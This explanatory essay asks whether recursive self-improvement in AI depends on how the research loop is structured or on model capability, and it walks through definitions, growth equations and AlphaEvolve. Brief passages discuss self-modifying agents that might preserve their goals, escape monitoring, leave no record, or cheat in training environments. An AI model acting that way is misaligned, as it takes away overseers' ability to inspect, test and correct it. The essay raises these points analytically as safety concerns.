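# Whether recursive self-improvement depends on system structure or on capability level

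## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help to produce better ones. The statistician I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1965, when no machine could take part in such work. AI systems now write much of the software at the companies that train them and help to run the experiments, so the idea applies to real organisations. The question is whether the process becomes recursive because of how its parts connect, with the product of one round used to make the next, or only once the AI reaches some level of ability. The answer affects whether to look for evidence in how a company uses its models or in the models' test scores.

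### Two laboratories

Two hypothetical laboratories, Alder and Birch, build AI models. Alder has the strongest model in the world but only sells access to it, and its engineers build the next model by hand with the tools they had before. Birch's model scores lower than Alder's on every test, but it writes the training code for its successor, which will write the training code for the model after it. Which laboratory is engaged in recursive self-improvement?

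On the structural answer it is Birch, because only Birch's product returns to the workshop. Burtsev (2026) defends a strong version of this view in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev models the point at which small improvements begin to amplify from one development cycle to the next, using a ratio called the reproduction number to mark it. In that model, the point depends on the structure of the research loop and need not fall at any particular level of capability. The loop includes the researchers, computers and tests as well as the AI, so a mediocre AI could be part of a strong loop.

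By the capability definition, neither laboratory has achieved recursive self-improvement yet. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Birch's model writes code while people decide what to build, so by this standard Birch has only useful automation. Alder may even be closer, because its managers could assign their model to work on the next one, while Birch would need a stronger model.

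Some of this disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, observe that everyone who uses the term means some feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but that people differ over how strong the feedback must be. The disagreement is also partly about facts, because the two answers imply different ways to speed the process up or slow it down.

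A proposal from June 2026 shows this. In a thread that Willison (2026) quoted, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that an easy way to slow recursive self-improvement is for the laboratory with the best model to agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else may. (Howard did not want a slowdown, and was addressing those who say they do.) The rule would make the leader behave like Alder. It would change who may use the model for what, but not the model's ability, so it could work only if structure matters a good deal. Howard thought that the frontier could not advance under such a rule, by definition. That doesn't seem to follow, because another laboratory could use the leading model to build a better one. The frontier would then have moved, even if the restriction now fell on the new leader.

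### Repetition, feedback, improvement, and getting better at improving

The word "recursive" tends to suggest four things at once, and they come apart in practice.

Alder repeats itself, training a new model every year by roughly the same steps with no contribution from the last one. A program that answers one question a hundred times and keeps the best answer also only repeats itself, yet it can score well. For this reason, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend comparing any supposedly self-improving system with a plain search that uses the same amount of computation.

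Feedback also requires the output of one round to enter the next as an input. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019), which deals with technology in general, defines a recursive process this way and points out that new technologies therefore change the conditions under which later ones appear. The definition does not require the change to be an improvement. Several studies cited by Chen and colleagues have found that models trained on data they generated themselves can become narrower or worse.

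So improvement needs separate evidence, from a test that wasn't used to steer the loop. In one study that Chen and colleagues describe, a model practised against itself and also judged the results. It accepted more and more of its own answers, but its accuracy on a hidden answer key stayed the same. In another, a robot's changes to its skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never managed the task they were for. Both systems had feedback but didn't improve, whereas Alder has improvement without the feedback, since people with better ideas and more chips can improve a model with no help from the previous one.

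The ability to improve is a further matter, and Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain it with a robot that is learning to grasp. If the robot updates its grip after failed attempts, it becomes better at grasping. Suppose it also notices that its practice includes too few cases of objects slipping, changes how it picks its practice cases, and keeps that change for later training. Now it has altered the process that makes it better. In symbols, with a prime for the next round:

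x′ = U(x, D; φ)

φ′ = R(φ, x, D)

Here x is what the robot can currently do, D is its latest experience, and φ is the *improver*, the procedure that selects experience, builds feedback and makes updates. U updates the robot, and R revises the improver. If φ′ always equals φ, the robot may keep improving for a long time by a method that never changes. Han and colleagues use the term recursive self-improvement only when the revised φ goes back into the top line and governs later learning, though the revision could still be a bad one.

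Researchers can test whether a new improver is better than the old one by giving both the same starting system and budget and comparing what they produce. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. They read 26 studies whose authors claimed a better improver and found that only four had made this comparison. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the improver revises itself once with the knowledge it has gained and once without it. The version made with that knowledge must beat both the other version and the original improver.

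The distinction matters for Birch because its next model might be better at answering customers' questions but no better at writing training code. Birch would then have feedback and a better product, but no more help with the following round than it had with this one. In their survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a series of successively better systems does not by itself establish that the capacity to produce further improvements has grown. A fixed improver can produce such a series, and many useful systems work that way.

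### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is a very large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, but the work starts well before that, with an idea such as a change to the network's design or to the mixture of text it learns from. Someone writes code to try the idea. A full training run is expensive, so researchers begin with small experiments and carry forward what works. Other staff gather, filter or generate the data. The main training run then takes place on a large cluster of chips, while people watch for faults. Further training turns the resulting text predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves problems. Testers examine the model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and the company decides whether to release it.

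OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of the company's research as the work of getting one new improvement through all of these steps and into a core model. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. Some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, occur at every stage of training, which is partly why the research group Epoch AI decided against sorting the work by stage. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead groups more than sixty tasks under six activities: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task gets a score from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the work from end to end with little or no human involvement.

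AI can contribute at any of these points. It has gone furthest in code. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. AI also works on infrastructure. In a video that Willison transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that moving Claude to a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but that one of the company's models had got it running on AMD's chips in three days. Models also produce training data. In STaR, a method included in Liu and colleagues' survey, a model writes out chains of reasoning and then trains on those that a filter selects. Other models serve as judges in testing.

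AI is used least for making research decisions. OpenAI found that its researchers increased their use of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) in every category of work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and choose whether to scale a system up.

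*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating the sum of these contributions as a measure of recursion, because more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. Suppose Birch's model writes code ten times as fast as before, but every experiment still waits in the same queue for the same chips. AI's share of the labour has risen sharply, but the next model still arrives at about the usual time. A measure of recursion therefore has to show how much a change in one part of the process affects another part.

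### Elasticity

The standard economic measure of this is elasticity, the percentage change in an output that results from a one percent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed.

Say Birch runs 10,000 experiments a year and gets 200 usable improvements out of them. If it runs 1% more experiments (10,100) and gets 0.5% more improvements (201), the elasticity of improvements with respect to experiments is 0.5. If the elasticity keeps that value over a wider range, doubling the experiments multiplies the improvements by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so Birch gets 283. An elasticity of 1 would give 400, and a higher elasticity would give more.

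This calculation works only if other inputs stay the same. If Birch had also hired a fifth more researchers that year, the extra improvements would reflect both changes, and dividing one percentage by the other would no longer give the elasticity. Real laboratories nearly always change several things at once.

### When progress feeds on itself

Now let the input be the current state of the technology itself. Let S be the efficiency of a laboratory's software, measured by how little computing power it needs to train a model of a given ability. In Brown's example from the same video, a discovery lets a company train a model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100, which raises S from 1 to 4. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the gain between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700 for training a model to the level of GPT-2, an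 early language model.

Their starting point is a model of innovation from the economist Charles Jones. If the number of researchers stays fixed, and one picks units that remove the constants, it reduces to

dS/dt = S^(1−b)

The left side is the speed at which S rises. The right side makes that speed depend on the current level of S, with an elasticity of 1 − b. Better software makes the next discovery easier, which lowers b, but the easy discoveries come first, which raises it. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, S^(−b), so the sign of b determines whether that rate rises, falls or stays constant as S grows.

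If S starts at 1, the solution is S = (1 + bt)^(1/b), or e^t when b is zero. With time measured in years, S doubles on the following schedule.

| Value of b | First doubling (years) | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 18.7 |

When b is −0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. These intervals add up to exactly two years, so S doubles infinitely many times in that period. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for growth of this kind, in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true before the two years are up, but it doesn't predict when.

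At b = 0 the doubling time is constant, so growth is exponential. If b is even slightly above or below zero, growth is no longer exponential.

When b is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. S keeps rising and reaches 36 after ten years, while exponential growth from the same start would have brought it to about 22,000. Cunningham and colleagues call this regime "fizzling out". It still contains a feedback loop, because every gain in S speeds up the next one, and Birch could truthfully report that its software had never improved faster in absolute terms. But the speed of improvement grows more slowly than S itself, so the percentage growth rate falls.

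Most technologies seem to be in this position. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1, which puts b well above zero, and that steady growth has required an ever larger research effort. Historical estimates for AI software also suggest that b is above zero if one leaves out the help that AI gives to its own research. Finding out whether that help is enough to bring b below zero requires empirical evidence, because a diagram of the loop doesn't show it.

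The equation also makes the disagreement between the structural and capability answers more precise. Let b be 0.5, and suppose Alder now uses its own model and starts at S = 4, while Birch starts at 1. Alder's software then improves twice as fast as Birch's in absolute terms but takes twice as long to double, and improvement fizzles at both laboratories. Alder's higher starting level only places it further along the same curve. For the outcome to depend on capability, b itself would have to fall as models improve, perhaps because a model that can choose good experiments as well as code them removes a step where work had been waiting for people. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this because they do not assume that elasticities stay constant.

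## What counts as recursive self-improvement

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay saying that recursive self-improvement (RSI) had not yet arrived. The same month, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 460* that a form of it seemed to have started at Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, also co-wrote the essay, and both texts drew on the same internal data. The newsletter uses two definitions of RSI, while the essay uses one. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, productivity gains at AI laboratories begin to compound. Clark thought the prosaic version had probably begun.

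Other writers have added many more definitions. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms that 28 publications since 1965 use for the process or its result. Most of the terms appear once. Only five of the 28 entries use some form of "recursive self-improvement" as their term. Most of the others name something the process might lead to, such as an intelligence explosion, a singularity or explosive growth.

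The definitions use different criteria for whether RSI has begun: where the AI's output goes, whether the AI changes its own workings, what it can do without people, or how fast progress becomes.

### Feedback into later AI

The widest definition requires only that models' abilities contribute in some way to improving models. METR attributes this usage to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the web forum LessWrong. Journalists use it too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and defined recursive self-improvement that way. Birch would qualify immediately, however small its model's contribution.

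LessWrong may not belong on that list. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* quotes the forum's wiki, which defines RSI as "making improvements on one's own ability of making self-improvements". This condition is stricter because it applies to the improver, not only to what the improver produces.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, built a three-level scale around the same condition. The lowest level is self-modification, in which a system changes its code without working any better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. In weak self-improvement, one part of the system tunes another for the system's task, and the easy gains soon run out. Strong self-improvement, the only kind Yampolskiy calls recursive, requires a system that "gets better at getting better", so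 that each new version is better than the original at optimising later versions. Engineering a faster type of memory would count as strong self-improvement, but buying more memory would not.

Yampolskiy adds that, in theory, a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time. That doesn't follow from the rest of the definition. A system can get better at finding improvements while the remaining ones get harder to find, and if the difficulty rises faster than the skill, progress slows.

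Cunningham and colleagues say the phrase "recursive self-improvement" plausibly comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. In a 2007 chapter, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He expected true recursive self-improvement to appear only after such an AI had reached general intelligence. The structural and capability answers therefore both go back to the early literature, where they did not compete, because structure was part of the definition and capability was part of a forecast about when a system with that structure would start to show results.

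### An AI that rewrites itself

Lermen objects that people now say "RSI" whenever AI automates AI research. Lermen points out that in 2008 Yudkowsky meant something narrower, a single AI rewriting the cognitive algorithm it runs on. Suppose an AI finds that its working memory is too small for research. In the narrow sense of RSI, it locates the fault in its own workings and edits the memory directly. A current AI doing research might notice the same fault, but it doesn't understand how its own network works. It would have to curate data, tune settings, train a model and see whether the score goes up, roughly as human researchers do.

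Fortune (2026) made a similar distinction when it reported on autoresearch, Karpathy's setup in which an AI agent runs machine-learning experiments by itself. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, left it running overnight and reported that it ran 37 experiments and improved performance by 19%. Fortune judged this to be close to RSI but not quite the same, because the agent wasn't refining its own training setup. Autoresearch would probably count under the widest definition, since a model was used to improve a model.

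Online discussions sometimes distinguish "easy" from "hard" recursive self-improvement. In the easy kind, a model trains its successor from scratch. In the hard kind, a model would make itself more efficient while keeping its memories and goals intact, but nobody knows whether this is possible with neural networks.

Lermen's objection fits the history of Yudkowsky's phrase, but the idea is older. In 1965, Good described machines that design better machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this as a feedback process in the development of technology, which need not involve one program rewriting its own code.

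Lermen distinguishes the two mainly because they would have different consequences. An AI that could see and edit its own workings would get fast feedback, and Lermen thinks it would very likely improve rapidly. Lermen expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially too, but to be slower than direct self-editing and liable to go wrong, for instance if new models learned to cheat in training environments that weaker models had designed. A system that understands how its own preferences are stored may also be able to preserve them, whereas one that trains a successor has the same trouble as human developers in giving it the right goals. This point about goals seems sound, whatever one calls the process. The claim about speed is weaker, because an AI with full access to its own code might still find little there to improve.

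### An AI that can build its successor alone

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement in terms of ability. A month before the essay appeared, Clark (2026) called much the same thing "no-human-involved AI R&D" in *Import AI 455* and estimated at least a 60% chance that it would happen by the end of 2028.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the acronym ASARA for AI that could substitute for any remote worker in research and development at a leading AI company. It treats the claim that such systems would cause an intelligence explosion as a separate hypothesis, which some researchers hold. Later in 2025, a work by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, listed in Cunningham's catalogue, used a different definition. It requires ASARA to be able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a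 person, which amounts to 900 times the thinking time of the staff replaced.

An ability can also go unused. Suppose Alder's next model could design and train its successor without help, but Alder goes on selling access to it and having people build its models. Read literally, Anthropic's definition implies that Alder has achieved RSI, although nothing at Alder is improving itself. Later in its essay, Anthropic separates having the ability from using it, in a scenario where AI systems become capable of full RSI and then begin building their successors. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "R&D automatability", which avoids the problem. It applies once AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost, even if people keep doing the work because of regulation or slow adoption.

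*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a looser version, "autonomous" recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of producing, evaluating and installing successive improvements, with limited human direction. Anyone who uses the term has to specify how much people still do and at which steps, rather than just whether they are involved. One manager who approves each training run and a hundred engineers who check every line of code are both "humans in the loop", but they would slow the process by very different amounts.

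### Progress that speeds up

The remaining definitions concern the result. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert sets three conditions for RSI. Models must be able to keep producing further models, each generation must bring bigger improvements than the one before, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert grants that AI has become central to building AI, and even that models are improving themselves, but expects friction to break these conditions and calls the outcome "lossy self-improvement". For example, a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day.

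METR takes Lambert to mean growth that is faster than exponential, but Lambert's essay is less definite. "Bigger improvements" could mean bigger in absolute terms. Birch's software, in the equation dS/dt = S^(1−b), meets that condition when b is 0.5, even though its progress fizzles out. The condition excludes fizzling only if each improvement must be bigger as a percentage. Clark's prosaic version seems to require less. Productivity that rises by 20% every year compounds, but it grows only exponentially.

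*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity at a fixed date. This happens, for instance, if the yearly proportional growth rate of S equals the natural logarithm of S. If S starts at about 2.7, it reaches 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. The growth rate keeps rising, but S is finite on every date. As Cunningham and colleagues use the term, this would not be an intelligence explosion.

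### Three cases

A compiler turns the code people write into instructions a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own code. Yampolskiy imagines an optimising compiler that gets perhaps 20% faster the first time it does this and 3% faster the second time, then stops gaining speed after a few more rounds.

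The second case is a laboratory much like Anthropic in mid-2026. AI writes most of the code, while people choose the goals and judge the results.

In the third, a company trains a model on text from the web, some of which earlier models wrote, and so creates a loop that nobody planned.

| Definition of RSI | Compiler that compiles itself | Laboratory where AI writes most code | Model trained on web text |
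|---|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI to better AI (Karpathy, Patel and Musk, according to METR) | Yes, if a compiler counts as AI | Yes | Only if the older models' text helps |
| A better improver (Yampolskiy's strong form) | No, its optimising rules stay the same | Unknown until someone compares how well successive models improve AI | No |
| Rewriting one's own workings (Lermen) | By the letter, yes, but it has no understanding of itself | No, the AI helps to train another model | No |
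| Ability to build a successor alone (Anthropic; Clark's maximalist version) | No, people designed it | No, people set the direction | No |
| Compounding speed-up of laboratories (Clark's prosaic version) | No | Probably, in Clark's view | No |
| Faster-than-exponential growth (Lambert, as METR reads him) | No, the gains shrink to zero | Not on current estimates | No |

The model trained on web text has feedback but may not improve, since Karpathy told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models collapse if they train on their own output for too long. If the model doesn't improve, even the widest definition would exclude it.

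The compiler is a problem for Lermen's claim about speed. It has complete access to its own code and can use each new version immediately, yet it stops improving within a few rounds because it applies a fixed set of rules and runs out of places to apply them. Unlike a compiler, an AI that understood itself could invent new rules. How fast it improved would then depend on how many useful rules were left to invent and how hard they were to find, and access to its own code would not determine either.

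Nearly all the disagreement is about laboratories where people use AI to build better AI. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), denies that it is genuine RSI when AI writes more than 80% of a company's code, because people still decide which part the AI should improve and must check its work line by line. Yampolskiy would call this arrangement "indirect" at most. Human scientists were already building better AI with better software tools in 2015, but Yampolskiy did not count that as self-improvement because the scientists themselves stayed the same. That objection does not apply to Burtsev's model, in which the system that improves itself may include the scientists. Clark sees the prosaic version of RSI starting, but calls the evidence suggestive and not conclusive. These writers could all agree on how much code the AI writes and who chooses the experiments, and still disagree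 about whether the result is RSI.

The cases also show that the definitions can't be ranked from loose to strict. A compiler rewrites itself but cannot design a successor. An AI that designed and trained an entirely new network by itself would design a successor without rewriting itself, which would meet Anthropic's definition but not Lermen's. METR describes the dispute as being about how strong the feedback must be. That fits some of the definitions but not Lermen's, which is about the kind of change an AI makes, not how much the change helps.

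### Too wide and too narrow

Cunningham and colleagues object that if RSI means a technology contributing to its own improvement, it could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Smiths forge hammers with hammers, and engineers design computer chips on computers. A definition this wide can't help anyone judge whether progress at a laboratory is about to change pace. Some of its supporters may not mind. Karpathy said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI was an extension of computing, and on that view it isn't odd for AI to have a loop that computing has had for decades.

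A definition that requires full autonomy has the opposite fault. If AI did 99% of the research work at Birch while a few people chose among the experiments it proposed, Anthropic's definition would not count this as RSI. Yet Anthropic itself argues that progress could still accelerate in a compounding way even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research directions, because each person would be steering far more work. Someone who waited for full autonomy before looking for these effects could miss most of them.

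AI research could also become fully autonomous while speeding up very little. Cunningham's catalogue includes a milestone that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls "adequacy", when machines can just barely keep a field going without people. An AI at that stage might build its successor alone but take ten years to do it. Good overlooked this possibility in 1965, when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress.

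### Why some economists dropped the term

To avoid this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues don't use RSI as a technical term. They study *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. If Birch doubles its stock of chips and its models then improve faster, the speedup counts only if progress would have sped up with the old chips and the same staff. The condition may also hold for a while and then fail.

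Two of the paper's authors explain in their note for METR that they care about RSI because they want to forecast how capable AI will become. The new term suits that purpose because whether people or machines do the work matters little for a forecast, though it matters a great deal to anyone who, like Lermen, worries about the successor's goals. A laboratory with people at every step could have self-sustaining acceleration, while an AI working entirely alone might not. In the simplest of the economists' models, human researchers could produce the acceleration without AI taking part in the research, if each software discovery made the next one easy enough to find.

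### What remains without the word

Whether Anthropic "had" recursive self-improvement in June 2026 is a question about what the term means, which is why Clark could answer both yes and no in one month. Once people agree on what the AI does, what humans do and how fast the models improve, they can't learn anything more by arguing about the label.

The dispute over whether RSI depends on structure or capability is also partly about the meaning of the term. Anthropic defines RSI as a capability, so it depends on capability by definition, while the widest definition refers to structure and so makes RSI depend on that instead. Neither answer helps predict what will happen at Alder or Birch.

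The remaining question is whether a small rise in AI ability, with staff and chips held constant, increases later research productivity by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. Burtsev keeps the term RSI and calls a loop that meets this condition self-amplifying. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term but arrive at a closely related condition, so the question can be studied without first agreeing on vocabulary. Researchers can then investigate whether a loop meets the condition because someone changed how its parts connect, for example by testing the AI's proposals faster, or because the AI became more capable. They can investigate autonomy and self-rewriting as possible causes in the same way. Either might strengthen a loop by removing a wait for people or for a new training run, and either could make an AI harder to control even if its progress never accelerated.

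## Which system is improving: model, laboratory or industry

When Birch's model writes the training code for its successor, its own weights do not change, so it is as capable at the end of the job as it was at the start. If "self" means the model, this is not self-improvement. But Birch will soon have a better model, which it will use to build another, so the laboratory has improved partly through its own product.

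The agent is a system between the model and the laboratory. It consists of a model and its harness, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines as the instructions, tools, memory and control code around the model. An agent can edit its harness while the model's weights stay frozen. If Birch's agent writes a debugging trick into a file and reads the file again next week, the agent has improved without any change to the model.

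Now suppose Birch stops using its own model and rents Alder's, which writes better code. Alder's model helps build Birch's, but Birch's work doesn't improve Alder's model, so neither company has a loop of its own. If Alder's engineers then adopt a training method Birch has published, and their next model writes better code as a result, a loop runs through both companies. Birch would see this as a supplier's product that keeps getting better.

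The system's boundary also determines what counts as an outside input in a test for self-sustaining acceleration. For a laboratory that buys its chips, a better chip is an outside input even if AI helped to design it. Google designs its own chips, so for Google the same improvement can come from inside the system.

### Improvement without a self-changing agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Eric Drexler argued for drawing the boundary of the improving system round the whole research process. Recursive improvement, he argued, would be "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". Much of the writing on AI risk at the time instead pictured an intelligence explosion as the work of one agent that rewrites itself.

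According to this argument, AI research is a collection of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. If advances in AI let people gradually automate any human task, they will also let people automate the parts of AI research that humans still do. Each step speeds up research, including research on how to automate the next task, without any system having to alter itself.

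Drexler calls the automated tasks services, and one of them is developing new services. Self-driving cars show how this can work. The developer gathers experience from the whole fleet, builds an upgraded version of the software, tests it and sends it to the cars, which don't rewrite their own software on the road.

Drexler also thought that a single self-improving agent would be harder to build, because "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". An agent that could do all of AI research would need everything the research process contains, and would also have to be tightly integrated and autonomous. Language models have weakened this part of the argument. One general model can now write code, analyse results and summarise papers, so combining many research skills in one system has proved easier than Drexler expected. The claim about recursion has held up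 better, since new frontier models are still produced by a laboratory's training runs, not by the old model editing itself. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler wrote that systemic recursive improvement was in its early stages.

The argument assumes that every human task will yield to automation, though, and it doesn't give a rate, so progress could still fizzle out.

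Burtsev puts the boundary in much the same place and allows people inside it, as does *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. So if review is holding up the work and Birch's engineers learn to review AI-written code twice as fast, the loop gets stronger even though the model is the same.

### What a single agent would change

Someone worried about an agent that rewrites itself may reply that this choice of boundary hides the dangerous case. Lermen argued that such an agent would get faster feedback than a laboratory does and might be able to keep its goals.

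Self-improvement by a single agent could also be harder to monitor. Improvements made in a laboratory leave code reviews, chip bookings and training logs that many employees can see. Drexler counts it as an advantage of ordinary research that its component tasks are open to inspection. An agent that changed itself might leave no record outside its own memory, and safety tests of an earlier version would not cover the current one.

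These differences matter a lot for safety, but they don't always go together. A company can hide its best model from everyone outside, and an agent is easy to inspect if it keeps its notes in a file that staff read. It therefore seems better to record speed, visibility and what happens to the goals separately for each loop than to infer them from where the boundary lies. Drexler's more reassuring view, that development services are docile by default, depends on each service keeping to its task. That assumption is reasonable for a program that tunes one piece of code, but much less so for an agent with access to most of a laboratory's computers.

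### Tracing a loop

It is easier to choose a boundary after following an improvement all the way round. This takes five steps:

1. List the AI's outputs that go back into the production of AI, and leave out the rest.
2. For each output, identify the layer that it changes.
3. Note what stays fixed.
4. Find out who or what checks a change before it takes effect.
5. Measure how long it takes before the change benefits later work of the same kind.

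Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, distinguish four layers that a system can modify. The shallowest is the prompt, the text given to the model. In Self-Refine, for example, a model criticises its own draft and writes a new one, but the benefit ends with the task. Changes to memory last longer, as when an agent builds a library of reusable skills. A system may also change a model's weights, or the scaffold code that controls when to call the model and what to do with its answers.

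A laboratory's loop can reach two further layers in Chen, Wang and Qu's classification. The evaluator is the test or judge used to decide which changes are better, and the research process includes the experiments, algorithms and infrastructure behind later models.

The parts of an improvement loop that stay fixed limit what it can achieve. If the evaluator measures only a program's running time, the loop can make the program faster but can't detect that it is the wrong program. Chen, Wang and Qu call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator "bounded self-refinement". They reserve the term "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or the machinery of improvement.

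### How closed a loop is

Chen, Wang and Qu grade self-improvement loops by who or what validates each improvement. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change, as when a programmer reads an AI's suggestion before accepting it. In a human-on-the-loop system, an automatic signal such as a test result picks out promising changes, while people audit the outcome and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

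Chen, Wang and Qu collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study the middle arrangement. Closed loops were rare in every category. These findings are better evidence about published research than about the leading companies, which may not publish their most advanced work. A single annotator sorted the papers with the help of keyword rules, so the sorting is approximate.

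Greater closure isn't always an advance. Early systems for revising answers often let a model criticise itself with no outside check, which could make its reasoning worse. Newer systems use an external signal, such as the result of running code. According to the survey, this shift made the systems somewhat less autonomous but more reliable.

A closed loop also doesn't necessarily produce much improvement. Burtsev points out that a highly autonomous workflow can produce work that fails evaluation or never reaches a successor model, while a laboratory full of people may pass on AI's contributions efficiently. Burtsev uses "operational closure" to mean the share of the potential gain that is passed on, which differs from what the survey means by its similar term.

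### A real loop with a small return

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better programs, is a good case for the procedure because its developers published figures for an improvement that went back into training. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) explains that a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that scores any version. The agent then picks earlier versions from a database and shows them to Google's Gemini models, which suggest edits. The evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the promising ones go into the database for use in later attempts.

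One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program tuned for a particular chip, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel cuts a large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve looked for a rule to choose the size. The team collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work with and kept the other half to test the result. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had designed, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

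The gap between the two figures comes from how little of the training the kernel accounted for. A 23% speed-up reduces running time by about 19%. If that shortened the whole of training by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of it, and even a kernel that ran instantly would have saved no more than that. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of a 700-fold gain in training efficiency between 2019 and 2026 gives another comparison. It works out at about 2.5 times a year, and at that pace a 1% gain takes four days. (The two figures measure slightly different things, since a faster kernel saves time on the chips without reducing the amount of arithmetic.)

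The 1% saving could also help AlphaEvolve only if Google used the saved time for further training or experiments, those produced a better Gemini, and AlphaEvolve started using it. If all of this happened, and the savings from AlphaEvolve's later discoveries grew in full proportion to Gemini's training efficiency, a discovery that would have saved 1% would save 1.01%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that feedback for improving AlphaEvolve took months.

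The saving in engineers' time may have mattered more. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an announcement from the same week, gives the human effort as weeks. Either way, the saving strengthens the loop only if the engineers use the freed time to improve AI.

How closed the loop is depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Within one search, AlphaEvolve proposes, scores and keeps programs without anyone reviewing each one, so the inner loop is closed. The outer loop, which runs through Gemini's training, is human-on-the-loop at most, because people chose the task, wrote the evaluator and control what goes into production. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats AlphaEvolve as evidence of useful help in particular settings rather than of autonomous, open-ended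 self-improvement, which seems right.

A year later, the agent was contributing to the loop in more ways. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, the chips on which Google trains Gemini. One of the agent's circuit designs was built into the silicon. In two days, the agent also found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months.

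| Step | Kernel for training Gemini (2025) | Circuit for the next TPUs (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Output that returns | A rule for choosing tile sizes | A circuit design |
| Layer it changes | Research process, through training software | Research process, through hardware |
| What stays fixed | The kernel's arithmetic and the timing test | Presumably what the circuit has to compute |
| Who checks | Timings on real chips, then people who control deployment | Probably verification tools and chip designers, as with an earlier circuit |
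| Time to return | Days to find, months to reach AlphaEvolve | Possibly years, since chips take that long to design |
| Reported effect on training | 1% less time | Google DeepMind gave no figure |

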